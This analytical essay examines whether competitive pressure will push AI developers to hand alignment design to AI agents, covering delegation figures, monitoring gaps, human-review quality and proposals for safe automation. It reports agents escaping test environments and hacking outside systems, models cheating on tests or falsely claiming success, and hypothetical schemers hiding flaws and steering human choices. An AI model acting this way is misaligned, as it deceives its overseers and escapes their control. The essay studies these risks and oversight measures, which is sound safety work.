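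A short-lived lead has the opposite effect. If B notices that A has delegated and follows before any customers have moved, A ends up with 20 and would have done better not to delegate. Each developer can then keep people in charge on condition that the other does too. This requires each to see what the other is doing, which is difficult because companies make these decisions in private.

Delegation can also spread without any careful developer changing its mind, because developers may disagree about the risk. Suppose A puts the chance of an accident at 25% and B puts it at 5%. A keeps people in charge, B delegates, and B takes 80% of the market. Most of the AI that people use then comes from a developer whose agents chose the design.

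An agreement between A and B could remove the $30 billion that either gains by getting ahead, but an impatient developer would still gain $19 billion from finishing sooner. Such a developer would have a reason to break the agreement even if it fully trusted its rival.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The clearest example of a developer changing a safety commitment because of its rivals came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It made the change in a rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

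If every developer adopted this rule, only one with a significant lead would have to pause, so in a close race nobody would. Anthropic can reasonably reply that pausing alone may let a less careful developer take the market. In the example, a developer that holds back while its rival delegates expects to get $5 billion and still faces the risk of an accident caused by its rival.

Transformer's headline for the change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, proved too strong, since OpenAI paused part of its training that summer after a security incident, as Axios reported in August. People at Anthropic still decide whether to pause, so the change isn't an example of handoff. They have only given themselves more room to continue. A developer under pressure can therefore save time by requiring less before it goes ahead, without delegating anything. Apollo's argument leaves out this possibility, which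 could matter as much as delegation, since people could keep design authority and use it to approve weaker designs.

### How far delegation has gone

Anthropic has published more figures on delegation than other developers. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement in a task) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, called "AI collaborates", agents do large pieces of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and put the pieces together. At AL4, called "AI leads", an agent completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would find a problem, decide how to address it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

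By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This R&D includes both alignment and capabilities work. Mint also reports that Anthropic found no area of its R&D at AL5. The next table lists these figures alongside others from Pistillo and colleagues, and separates what the companies reported from what Apollo worked out.

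| Function | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Claude wrote over 90% of the code merged at Anthropic (November) | Reported by Anthropic |
| Execution | AI collaborates on or leads over 90% of Anthropic's AI R&D (August) | Reported by Anthropic |
| Execution | Agents do 5.7 days of work for each human workday in OpenAI's research organisation (November) | Reported by OpenAI |
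| Execution and smaller decisions | Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D (August) | Reported by Anthropic |
| Review | Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 | Reported by Anthropic |
| Review | People read at most about 0.0001% of all transcripts | Inferred by Apollo from Anthropic's figures |
| Review | 0.001% to 0.01% of coding agents' sessions go to a person for review | Inferred by Apollo from OpenAI's figures |
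| Direction-setting and authorization | People still set the main directions and make the major go/no-go decisions | Apollo's reading of company documents |

No outside party has checked any of the company figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic admits there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The rise to 26% may also exaggerate how much the agents improved. If a lot of work was already just below AL4 in February, a small improvement could have moved much of it up to AL4 at once.

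Still, the rise was fast. In six months, the ratio of work that Claude leads to work that it doesn't went from about 1 to 99, or less, to about 1 to 3, at least a 35-fold increase. Another such increase would bring the share that Claude leads to about 92% by February 2027. Two readings are far too few for a forecast, and the remaining work is probably harder to delegate. Even at 92%, a person could still approve every result, because AL4 includes human approval by definition.

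Pistillo and colleagues overlook this when they write in their summary that the 26% means developers are increasingly handing off "safety assessments and deployment decisions". The figures instead support the more careful account in the body of their report, where they find that decision-making is the least delegated of the three components and that senior people, such as chief executives and safety committees, still make the decisions with the most serious consequences. In a footnote, they say only that work at AL4 "plausibly" spares people the detailed decisions along the way.

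### What 50 transcripts a week means

The 50 transcripts a week are only the cases that Anthropic's monitoring system passes to people as possible safety problems. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, from which Apollo infers a total of 50 to 100 million a week on the company's most-used internal platform. Employees also look at what their own agents produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint on the company's speed as Claude wrote more, so people were evidently still reviewing code.

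Anthropic also could not realistically have had people read every transcript. If a transcript takes ten minutes to read, reading only the flagged ones would take more than 400 full-time staff, and reading all of them would take at least 200,000. A developer running this many agents has to delegate most of the monitoring to AI as well, whether or not it has rivals.

How much review developers delegate to AI is a poor guide to whether they will delegate the overall design. The amount to review grows with the amount of work, but the number of major design decisions doesn't have to. A company that runs ten times as many agents has ten times as many transcripts to review and perhaps the same number of deployments to approve. Developers may therefore hand over nearly all the review and keep the design decisions for years.

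So far, developers have delegated execution first, then review, and decisions last. They may be delegating whatever agents do well, which is a simpler explanation than competition. If so, people would give up design decisions only once agents could make them about as well as people do, whereas competition would lead people to give them up earlier. The figures don't show which explanation is right, because they don't measure the quality of the delegated work.

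Some evidence suggests that people defer to agents before they have reason to. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86% of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Apollo doesn't give the share who would have chosen the same option without the agent, so the size of the effect is unclear. But an agent that prepares the options and recommends one can strongly influence a decision that a person formally makes, so an organisation can lose design authority without anyone deciding to give it up.

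### Whether alignment design is under the same pressure

Competition affects alignment research less directly than product work. Customers may leave if a model is slow or weak, but they rarely see the overall design for keeping it safe. The quality and timing of that design therefore have little effect on sales, unless a late design delays a release.

If a developer can't release a model until people have approved the argument that it is safe, any delay in the alignment work delays the release, and all the commercial pressure falls on the design. If the developer releases models whether or not the design is ready, its alignment researchers can take as long as they like, but their work no longer protects anyone. So pressure on the design is greatest at the developers that take it most seriously. They can relieve that pressure by letting agents make the design decisions or by weakening the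 approval requirement, much as Anthropic loosened the conditions for a pause.

The limited evidence suggests that safety work isn't sheltered from automation. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that safety got about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI R&D in one week of July, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven R&D. Taken at face value, these figures mean that safety compute was about twice as likely as other R&D compute to be used for AI-driven work. Large training runs may explain much of the difference, if most of them count as capabilities work that AI doesn't drive. Anthropic also warns that compute is an imperfect measure of a developer's focus on safety, since safety research can take a lot of time and little compute. METR had planned to verify how much compute goes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the check fell out of the study's scope partway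 through.

These numbers describe execution, and agents can do a great deal of safety work while people keep control of the design. But the numbers are evidence against the idea that caution will keep alignment teams from delegating as much as their colleagues. A product team that falls behind loses money, but alignment researchers may believe they have to keep up with capabilities research to prevent a disaster that would hurt everyone. That belief could lead conscientious people to hand over the design sooner than commercial pressure would.

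Developers can also underestimate the downsides of delegating the design. Delegation saves time immediately, but no benchmark exposes a bad alignment idea, so developers discover the problems later, if at all.

### Whether incidents make delegation more expensive

In the two-developer example, both keep people in charge if they put the chance of an accident above 20%. A frightening incident could raise their estimates past that point, and several occurred in 2026. Pistillo and colleagues describe incidents at all the leading AI companies in which agents running internally escaped human control in limited ways. Agents had tried to hack government websites and other firms.

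Delegation of execution kept rising. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from about 80% around mid-year to over 90% in November, after most of the incidents. METR found that the company's progress remained fast through October, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call. Developers caught in the dilemma would be expected to support it, since each would gain if all of them slowed down but lose if it slowed down alone. But supporting the idea requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence that any of them would hold back.

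For decisions, there are signs of movement the other way. In a November filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it was considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its R&D. Pistillo and colleagues point out that it has not said which decisions. A firm list would be good evidence against their prediction, provided that Anthropic kept to it during the next close race. Anthropic has also published no figure since August for the share of work that Claude leads, so nobody outside the company knows whether the incidents affected that share.

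Incidents may change how developers delegate more than how much they delegate. After an accident, a developer can add monitoring and restrict what agents can access. If these measures lower its estimate of the risk from 20% back to 5%, delegation is more attractive than it was before the accident. Developers also learned little about delegating alignment design from the incidents of 2026, in which agents misbehaved while carrying out tasks. Nobody has traced any of those incidents to an alignment plan that an AI had chosen.

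The example also leaves out the harm to everybody else. Pistillo and colleagues note that the public may bear the consequences of the risks companies take. Suppose an accident costs the responsible developer $150 billion and the rest of the world $1,350 billion. If the developer had to pay the full $1,500 billion, it would delegate only if it thought the risk was below 2%, instead of below 20%. Legal liability might therefore slow the spread of delegation more than another incident would, if developers could pay such sums.

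### From code to design

Agents took over most of Anthropic's coding quickly, and Apollo expects them to take over decisions next. But writing code is mostly a crisp task, and a mistake in one file is usually easy to undo, so a developer could delegate a little, measure the result, and delegate more. A developer can't delegate the overall design this way, because it consists mostly of fuzzy tasks. Consistent with this, METR warns that AI may have sped up messy work less than well-specified work.

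Human review also became more valuable at Anthropic when Claude began writing most of the code, because the company needed more of it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that human labour in general should become more valuable just before full automation. The number of researchers could therefore stay high or grow as long as some essential activity, such as setting the direction of research, still depends on people.

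That is a reason to doubt that the coding trend will extend smoothly, but it isn't reassuring. Chan and colleagues also warn that research could be almost entirely automated and still be held up by one last human activity. When agents take over that activity, research could speed up dramatically while the measures of automation hardly move. In the earlier example of the 50-week project, if people keep only the seven weeks of design decisions, agents do 86% of the original work and the project takes 11.3 weeks. When agents take over the decisions too, their share rises by only 14 percentage points, to 100%, but the project takes five weeks and people have lost control of the design.

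### What developers should measure

We can't detect this last step from shares of code or counts of agents. Pistillo and colleagues give an example of how little such counts now mean. When OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem, they produced 130 billion tokens (pieces of text) in 88 hours, which one person reading full time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read. The human share of output is now close to zero, no matter who makes the decisions.

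Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures in March 2026, and organised many of them around what they call the oversight gap:

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

Delegation can widen the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight done. Faster agents produce more work to check, while researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to check it. But agents can also narrow the gap by taking over routine tasks, if people use the time they save for oversight. Chan and colleagues stress that the capacity for oversight isn't enough, since a company with the staff and tools to check a decision can still skip the check to save money.

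Three of the measures bear directly on design authority, and Chan and colleagues consider them among the most feasible for companies to start with:

- **AI use in high-stakes decisions.** Each time a company approves something like a large training run or a deployment, it asks the people involved what AI contributed. Did it provide the options, write the memo, or make a recommendation that they adopted with little change?
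- **Researchers' time.** Software records how long people spend on activities such as designing experiments, directing agents and reviewing their output.
- **Permission lists.** The company records which actions agents may take, and what human approval each action needs.

All three have weaknesses. Researchers may play down the AI's part in a decision to protect their reputations, and a company may understate how much it has automated because it fears government intervention. In its criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, METR found that a staff survey on the use of AI provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the company framed the questions. Time records can't show how hard somebody was thinking. A list may require human approval that is perfunctory in practice.

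A permission list still has one advantage for anyone testing Apollo's prediction, which is that it changes as soon as the rules do. If a developer stops requiring a person to approve alignment designs, the list shows the change that day, whereas most of the proposed measures are lagging indicators, which reveal automation only after it has happened. The list would also let each developer see whether its rivals were still keeping people in charge, which it needs to know if it will hold back only on condition that they do. Companies are unlikely to publish such details willingly, and Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments for some of the most sensitive measures. Toner and colleagues observe that outsiders now depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

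Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test whether human approval is meaningful by mixing deliberately flawed proposals with the agents' real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones the human decision-makers reject. Airport security agencies already test their staff in a similar way, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. For alignment designs, the test would estimate *d*, the catch rate in the earlier calculation about a person choosing among machine-written designs. If people rejected only 10% of the planted flaws, and were no better at spotting real ones, the design they chose would be sound 22% of the time, compared with 20% if they chose at random.

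## Human pace as a safety margin

People who reject only a tenth of the planted flaws slow a project down with almost no benefit. The case for keeping people in charge of the overall design depends on them rejecting more than that, and on some of the time they take protecting the project from mistakes.

An engineer who expects a bridge to carry 40 tonnes may design it to carry 80. The extra 40 tonnes are a safety margin, which is spare capacity kept on purpose between what a process must withstand and what would break it. Defenders of human-led research can argue that time works the same way:

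1. Alignment research will produce some serious flaws that no test exposes immediately.
2. A flaw does more damage as more work comes to rest on it, and after some steps, such as releasing a model, nobody can undo the damage.
3. People who have time to examine the work find some of these flaws.
4. Human steps hold back further building until people have had that time.
5. So a developer that removes the human steps to save time also removes protection.

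The margin in this argument is a length of time:

time margin = time until the flaw does damage nobody can undo − time needed to find the flaw and stop.

Suppose people need three weeks to find a flaw in a training method, and the developer plans to deploy a model trained with it in eight weeks, which leaves a margin of five weeks. If agents do the work before deployment ten times faster, the model is deployed in less than a week, and people find the flaw about two weeks too late. But if agents also find flaws ten times faster, they find this one half a week before deployment. The argument therefore depends on the third premise, that there are flaws that people find at their own pace and that agents don't find sooner.

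Slowness alone protects nobody. A flawed design that spends three weeks in somebody's inbox comes out three weeks later with the same flaw. A delay protects the project only if it does at least one of these things:

- It gives somebody time to find a flaw before others build on it.
- It limits how much unchecked work accumulates.
- It keeps a step reversible until somebody has looked at it.

Most of the time Anthropic's agents spend waiting for users probably fails this test, because the users are busy with other agents. A developer could remove that kind of delay without losing any safety.

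### A backlog of unchecked results

Suppose agents produce 50 results a week and people can check 10. If the agents don't wait for the checks, 320 of their 400 results will be unchecked after eight weeks. At a flaw rate of 2%, about six of those 320 will be flawed, and nobody will know which.

The danger depends on what relies on these unchecked results. If a safety case relies on 20 of them, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. With 50, the chance is 64%. Flaws also stay hidden longer as the backlog grows. A result that agents finish at the end of week eight has 320 others ahead of it, so people who check in order reach it 32 weeks later. By then the agents have produced another 1,600 results, some of which may depend on it.

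The developer could instead forbid anyone to use a result until a person has checked it. Unchecked work then does little harm, but people can check only 10 results a week, so 400 usable results take 40 weeks instead of eight. Few developers would accept a fivefold delay, and they don't need to, because most results never support anything important. If the design depends on 60 of the 400, people can check those in six weeks and leave the rest unchecked.

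That only works if somebody knows which 60 matter. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a developer who has an agent pick out the key papers must trust the agent's judgement of what is important. They suggest research on having agents regularly write a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read, but if all the original work shared a mistake, the new studies could repeat it and still score well.

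Backlogs can also appear suddenly. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 alerts at a company whose staff review about 50 a week, which would take them nearly two years to clear. They accept that the company could speed up in an emergency, but not necessarily by enough. If reviewers are fully occupied in a normal week, the company has no margin for a surge, however slow and careful they are. It needs more reviewers than it normally uses, and a competitor may see doing without the extra staff as an easy way to save money.

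### Gates and monitoring

A gate stops work until a person allows it to continue. Monitoring lets the work continue while people or AI systems watch it, so people respond after something has already happened, and if nobody acts, the work carries on.

An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how slowly people can respond. OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent's behaviour during training within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, but the run didn't stop until about 2.5 hours after that. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began. In 2.5 hours, an agent that works ten times as fast as a person can do about three working days of work, and one that works a hundred times as fast can do six weeks of work.

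According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, OpenAI then revised its procedures for stepping in and decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model. Discarding a training run is expensive, but OpenAI could still do it because it had not yet released the model.

OpenAI also has a rule for such cases. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* both report that a run stops if staff can't clear a flag within 30 minutes. Pistillo and colleagues trace a 30-minute expectation to OpenAI's technical report on the July attack on Hugging Face. If the rule was already in force in September, the run continued for about two hours past the limit. If a person has to enforce the deadline, the rule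 is still a form of monitoring. It would work as a gate, with a 30-minute delay, if software stopped the run automatically unless somebody cleared it.

Monitoring can still give people time to act when harm develops slowly. OpenAI replayed the July attack with its newer monitoring, and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment. That was more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, so even a team that took 2.5 hours to act would have had over a day to spare. But OpenAI ran this test itself, using safeguards it had built after learning what happened. Mediafax reports that the company did not discover another incident, on 18 June, until 11 August, 54 days later.

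Monitoring catches misbehaviour better than it catches bad designs. A monitor can recognise an agent breaking into a website, but an agent that writes a mistaken argument about safety breaks no rule and may set off no alert. Protection against a bad overall design therefore has to come mainly from gates before irreversible steps.

OpenAI introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment" for its Astra model. Such a gate adds more human judgement if a person has to understand the case for deployment than if good test scores are enough to pass.

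### Why good test scores are not enough

The UK AI Safety Institute's post *Automation collapse* explains why a developer can't leave the decision to tests. It concerns level 2 of the scale described earlier, where an AI "controller" writes the method and people check it only by experiment. The argument goes as follows:

1. The developer wants to be as confident in the AI-written method as it would be in a good human-written one.
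2. Passing the tests justifies that confidence only if an unsafe model would have failed them.
3. People could find out by studying what the controller did and why the models it trained should be safe. But then they are judging the method itself and no longer relying on tests alone.
4. Otherwise, they need a good reason to believe that the whole arrangement of controller, research environment, tests and trained models can be relied on.
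5. If they have such a reason, they have in effect written their own method for making safe AI, in which the controller fills in details. It therefore needs the same safety case as any other human-written method.

The AI-written method has "collapsed" into a human-written one, and people still have to show that it is safe. The safety case would have to deal with several known problems. Models already surpass their overseers in factual knowledge, so people may be unable to judge each step. Every step may look safe even though the whole is not. A model may detect that an argument contains a mistake but be unable to show people where it is. People may also err so consistently that they give the same wrong answer even when the question is asked differently.

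The controller might not search hard enough to find ways of passing the tests with an unsafe model. According to the post, a safety case that relies on this must explain why the search is limited enough for the tests to be trustworthy.

Automating the design therefore saves a developer less time than it seems to. In the earlier 50-week project, people spend seven weeks on design decisions. If they spend four of those weeks establishing that the design is safe, letting agents write it saves at most the other three. The developer can save the four weeks too, but only by accepting less confidence in the design's safety.

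The argument gives less support to keeping the whole project slow. It doesn't establish how long the human work takes, and the post recommends writing the safety case before the automated research begins. People could do most of their work at that stage and then let the agents run quickly within the limits that the safety case covers.

### The case for less automation

The post goes on to suggest that a developer with a good argument for an automated scheme should ask whether the argument would also support a less automated one, for these reasons:

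- A less automated scheme is easier to analyse, because the controller can do fewer things.
- It can use weaker models. The developer can start earlier, has more time to adjust the details, and runs less risk that the controller itself is misaligned.
- It is easier to secure, since people can confine or check a narrower range of actions.
- It may be cheaper, because weaker models cost less to run and the scheme may need fewer evaluations.

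Suppose a scheme depends on the controller's ability to build honeypots, which are situations designed to tempt a misaligned model into misbehaving. If a model can build them, the developer may not need a controller that plans its own experiments. The developer could instead train an attacker model to rewrite situations until a second model misbehaves, while people decide how the two models interact. This is close to a human-written method in which each model solves a bounded subproblem.

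One reader asked what "less automation" means, and an author conceded in reply that a more limited scheme may not always exist. The claim is also hard to test, because nobody has yet developed a good argument that people can recognise when automated safety work is correct. So the four advantages are good reasons to look for a simpler scheme, but they are not evidence that a developer will find one.

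Another reader suspected that the argument also applies to reading the AI's method, which the post treats as a way to avoid the collapse. A different commenter's restatement supports this suspicion. People can examine a process before running it or look at what it produces, and either way they need an argument that what they saw implies safety. Even if the process produces a readable proof of its own safety, they still need a reason to think that a person who accepts such a proof is right, especially when it is unlike anything people have judged before. This seems correct, and it means the human work is harder to avoid than the post claims.

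Reading AI-designed experiments also takes skill, because they can raise false alarms as well as hide problems. The controller might try many paraphrases of a harmless request until one of them makes a mostly well-behaved model do something bad. That would be a genuine weakness, but it might provide little evidence about whether the model intends harm. To tell such a weakness from an intent to harm, somebody has to understand in detail how the controller built the test.

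### Wrong assessments without sabotage

The collapse argument shows that people still have assurance work to do, but it doesn't show that errors will get past them. In a May 2026 paper, Bowkis and colleagues argue that serious errors could get through even if every agent is honestly doing its best. They set aside cases where scheming agents sabotage the research, or where nobody finds a way to align the next model and everyone knows it. They worry instead that an overall safety assessment could look convincing but be badly wrong, and that the developer would then deploy a misaligned model in good faith.

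An assessment can go wrong because individual results are wrong. Agents trained on flawed human judgement of fuzzy tasks learn those flaws, and current models already misreport their work on hard tasks. The paper cites tests with impossible coding tasks where Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. People can catch many such errors fairly easily today, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to get harder as the tasks do.

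People can also reach a wrong assessment by combining sound results badly. In the paper's example, agents write ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming, but all ten assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50% before any research, an honest model always passes each paper's test, and a scheming model passes each test half the time. If the model passes all ten, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%, but only if the tests are independent.

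Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case a schemer would pass every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 9%, roughly 90 times higher. Even a thousand more papers built on the same theory would leave the figure at 9%. If people spent a month examining the theory and reduced the chance that it is false to 1%, the figure would fall to about 1.1%. A month of slow work checking the theory can therefore do more for safety than any amount of fast work that assumes it is true.

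People share assumptions and make mistakes too. The paper gives four main reasons why errors in AI-generated research would be harder to catch:

1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be ones that people miss.
2. Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.
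3. The argument that a very capable AI is safe may use concepts that people can't follow.
4. Agents share weights, training data and training methods, so their errors may be more closely related than those of different human researchers.

The paper's introduction gives the volume of research as a fifth reason. A larger body of evidence can contain more hidden connections, and reviewers under pressure to get through it quickly will miss more. Errors would also spread further once agents invent the measures as well as the methods, because a flaw in a measure affects every project that optimizes for it.

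In most sciences, later work eventually exposes such errors. Physicists' mistaken belief in the aether did no great harm. With a dangerous AI system, people may discover that an assessment was wrong through a catastrophe after deployment. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do the fuzzy tasks reliably the first time, which nobody yet knows how to teach them.

The four reasons are plausible, but the paper has no measurements comparing how often reviewers miss AI and human errors. The second reason could even support the opposite conclusion. Human reviewers share many blind spots with human authors, so an unfamiliar kind of mistake might stand out, and a reviewer who looked at the file name would probably see the problem. Related errors also have an advantage, because when a person finds a mistake that all the agents make, the developer knows where else to look.

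Extra time helps with some of these problems more than others. People can use it to learn how agents typically fail, or to test a shared assumption by a different method. It helps much less with errors that agents have learned to make invisible to people, and not at all with an argument that no person can follow. A gate would still give some protection there, because a person who doesn't understand the case for deployment can refuse to approve it, but taking longer to decide wouldn't add to that protection.

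### Approval without judgement

Human review provides no protection if the reviewer approves everything. Suppose 2% of results are flawed and a careful four-hour check catches 80% of flaws. A reviewer can complete ten of these checks in a 40-hour week. If she is pressured to check all 50 results that arrive each week, she has 48 minutes for each and catches only 10% of flaws. Over eight weeks, she would let through about 0.3 flawed results out of 80 with careful checks, compared with about seven out of 400 with hurried ones.

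That is roughly as many flaws as the unchecked backlog contained, but a person has now approved each flawed result. Hurried approval can therefore be worse than none, because colleagues have less reason to be wary of an approved result than of an unchecked one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about using AI models to build, defend and test software, lists conditions under which human review makes an independent contribution. The reviewer must be able to do the task unaided, and must have more time than a competent person needs. She must see the evidence and how uncertain the machine is. She should record her judgement before she sees the machine's recommendation, and encounter planted faults often enough to stay alert. If she never overrules a machine known to make errors, she isn't really reviewing its work, even if that is officially her job.

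Reviewers can miss defects without realizing it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. The participants felt confident but missed defects that produced no visible error, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. More time would have helped only if they had also changed how they checked.

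The paper also cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, one needed human review 29.6% of the time and the other 39.2%, about a third more. A developer therefore can't use its agents' success rate alone to work out how many reviewers it needs.

In an Anthropic experiment published in October, professional analysts sided with their AI agent 86% of the time. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 50 analysts carried out a statistical study with Claude Code, and the researchers randomly chose which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each key decision. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* notes that the analysts would have agreed with the agents about 50% of the time if the agents had had no influence.

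Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Because the agent's side was chosen at random, these figures imply that analysts with a stated preference ended up on its side about 77% of the time. Those without one must therefore have followed it more often than the overall 86%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording a judgement first. The lower rate among analysts with a stated preference suggests this may help, though people who volunteer an opinion may simply be harder to persuade. It clearly isn't enough, since 60% still switched when the agent disagreed.

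The analysts often didn't notice the influence. In their explanations afterwards, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned where they got them. The agent had less effect on the final recommendation, which depended more on the numerical results. When the agent favoured extending the farm advice programme under study to all farms, 54% of analysts supported that option, compared with 36% when the agent favoured a different approach.

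The options were all defensible, so an analyst who followed the agent wasn't making a mistake. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* adds that the researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, so agents may have less influence in everyday use. But developers want people in charge of designs precisely to make decisions that have more than one defensible answer. If an agent's arbitrary preference determines those decisions, having a person decide takes time and adds little judgement.

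Working without AI didn't guarantee quality either. Mediafax reports that six of the 11 analysts who chose to work without an agent made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who had one. The group without agents was less experienced, so the comparison doesn't show that agents prevented errors. But slow, unaided human work can still go seriously wrong, even on a task that takes about 90 minutes.

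### When a rival keeps going

When one developer slows down for safety, it can also increase the danger elsewhere. The Next Web reported that OpenAI slowed its work to strengthen its safeguards days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. OpenAI's delay did no harm to safety if Anthropic was right, but it might have made everyone less safe if a developer with worse safeguards had used the time to get ahead.

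Suppose that the main risk comes from whichever developer first builds a dangerous system. Developer A is ahead, and would run a 10% risk of catastrophe without a gate and a 5% risk with one. Developer B is less careful and would run a 20% risk. If the delay at A's gate gives B a probability *p* of getting there first, the total risk is

5% × (1 − *p*) + 20% × *p*.

At *p* = 0.2 the total risk is 8%, below the 10% A runs without a gate, so the gate is worth having. At *p* = 0.5 it is 12.5%, and A would do better without the gate. The two choices are equally risky when *p* is one third. If B's risk were also 10%, A's gate would reduce the total risk unless B was certain to overtake.

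This favours short delays over long ones. If capabilities research runs at twice its old speed, a rival makes about 12 weeks of progress at the old pace during a six-week review. That could matter when two developers are a month apart, but hardly at all when one is a year ahead. The example also assumes that B learns nothing from A. If A finds a flaw that B's design shares and tells B about it, A's review lowers the risk at both developers.

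## When handing over the overall design could be justified

Keeping people in charge of alignment designs is worth the delay only if they judge designs better than the available AI would. Nobody has shown that an AI judges them better, but that could change. A developer that still kept people in charge would then lose time and get worse designs. It should decide beforehand what evidence would justify handing over the design, because a developer that is behind schedule will be tempted to accept whatever evidence it has.

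### An AI as good as the best alignment researchers

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith proposes aiming for an "alignment MVP", named after Leike's idea of a minimum viable product. This is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. People might manage to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence directly.

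That is a good reason to aim for an alignment MVP, but it isn't a test of whether a developer has one. Experts disagree about which alignment research is good, so the developer would first have to say whose standard it is using. An agent that learned to satisfy one group of researchers might look useless to another.

A developer with an alignment MVP also wouldn't have to hand over the design. Carlsmith distinguishes having one from reaching the later point when people no longer contribute meaningfully to the safety or quality of the research. Companies don't usually let their best engineer approve her own work, and they could treat an equally good AI the same way.

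### Evaluating the work and the process behind it

A reader who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can work through the physics, or can find out who wrote and reviewed the book. Carlsmith calls the first kind of check output-focused and the second process-focused. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent such a story. The same story from a superintelligence would prove very little, because a superintelligence could invent it.

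Passing review is weaker evidence that an AI's design is sound if the AI hides flaws on purpose. Suppose that 10% of its designs have a serious flaw, and that reviewers pass every sound design. The reviewers catch 80% of honest mistakes but only 20% of deliberately hidden flaws. About 2% of the designs that pass review are flawed if the AI is honest, compared with about 8% if it hides its flaws, even though the reviewers did the same work.

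People usually have good reason to think that a human colleague is trying to do the job well. With an AI, they need other evidence. They can train it on physics problems of one difficulty, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict its performance on problems they can't mark. They can also examine its internal workings for evidence of its motives. But a scheming AI could behave well whenever people study it, so much of the case for trusting it depends on tests for scheming. Without convincing tests, a developer has to rely on checking outputs, which works well for code but badly for an overall design.

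### Starting with work that people can check

Carlsmith proposes that developers begin the handover by automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. Chen and colleagues have started on this with agents that reduce failures that public benchmarks already measure. Developers would then use this automated labour to improve their evaluation methods, and use the improved methods to automate conceptual research.

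He defines conceptual research by how people can evaluate it, not by how hard the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it wouldn't count because astronomers could test its predictions. A safety case for a new model would at least partly count, because people have to judge it before the deployment that would test it.

In the middle stage, agents could run experiments such as these:

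- Developers keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data. Physicists from other fields then try to reproduce the results with the AI's help, although they couldn't have judged them alone.
- Researchers insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss the mistakes, and test whether AI assistance helps them do better.
- An AI that knows nothing after a certain date helps people forecast later events, whose outcomes the researchers already know.

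The step from these experiments to conceptual alignment research is the most doubtful. A method that helps people judge string theory may fail on arguments about whether a new kind of AI is safe, where nobody knows the right answers. The plan is also circular unless people can build an alignment MVP without first making major conceptual advances. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can, and compares this to building an AI physicist, which wouldn't necessarily require its makers to do much physics.

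The comparison with an AI physicist is of limited help, because physicists can test the AI's predictions in a laboratory. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, since people have to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He also accepts that larger advances might be necessary, in which case the developer would need an AI's conceptual help to justify relying on such help.

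### Clymer's conditions

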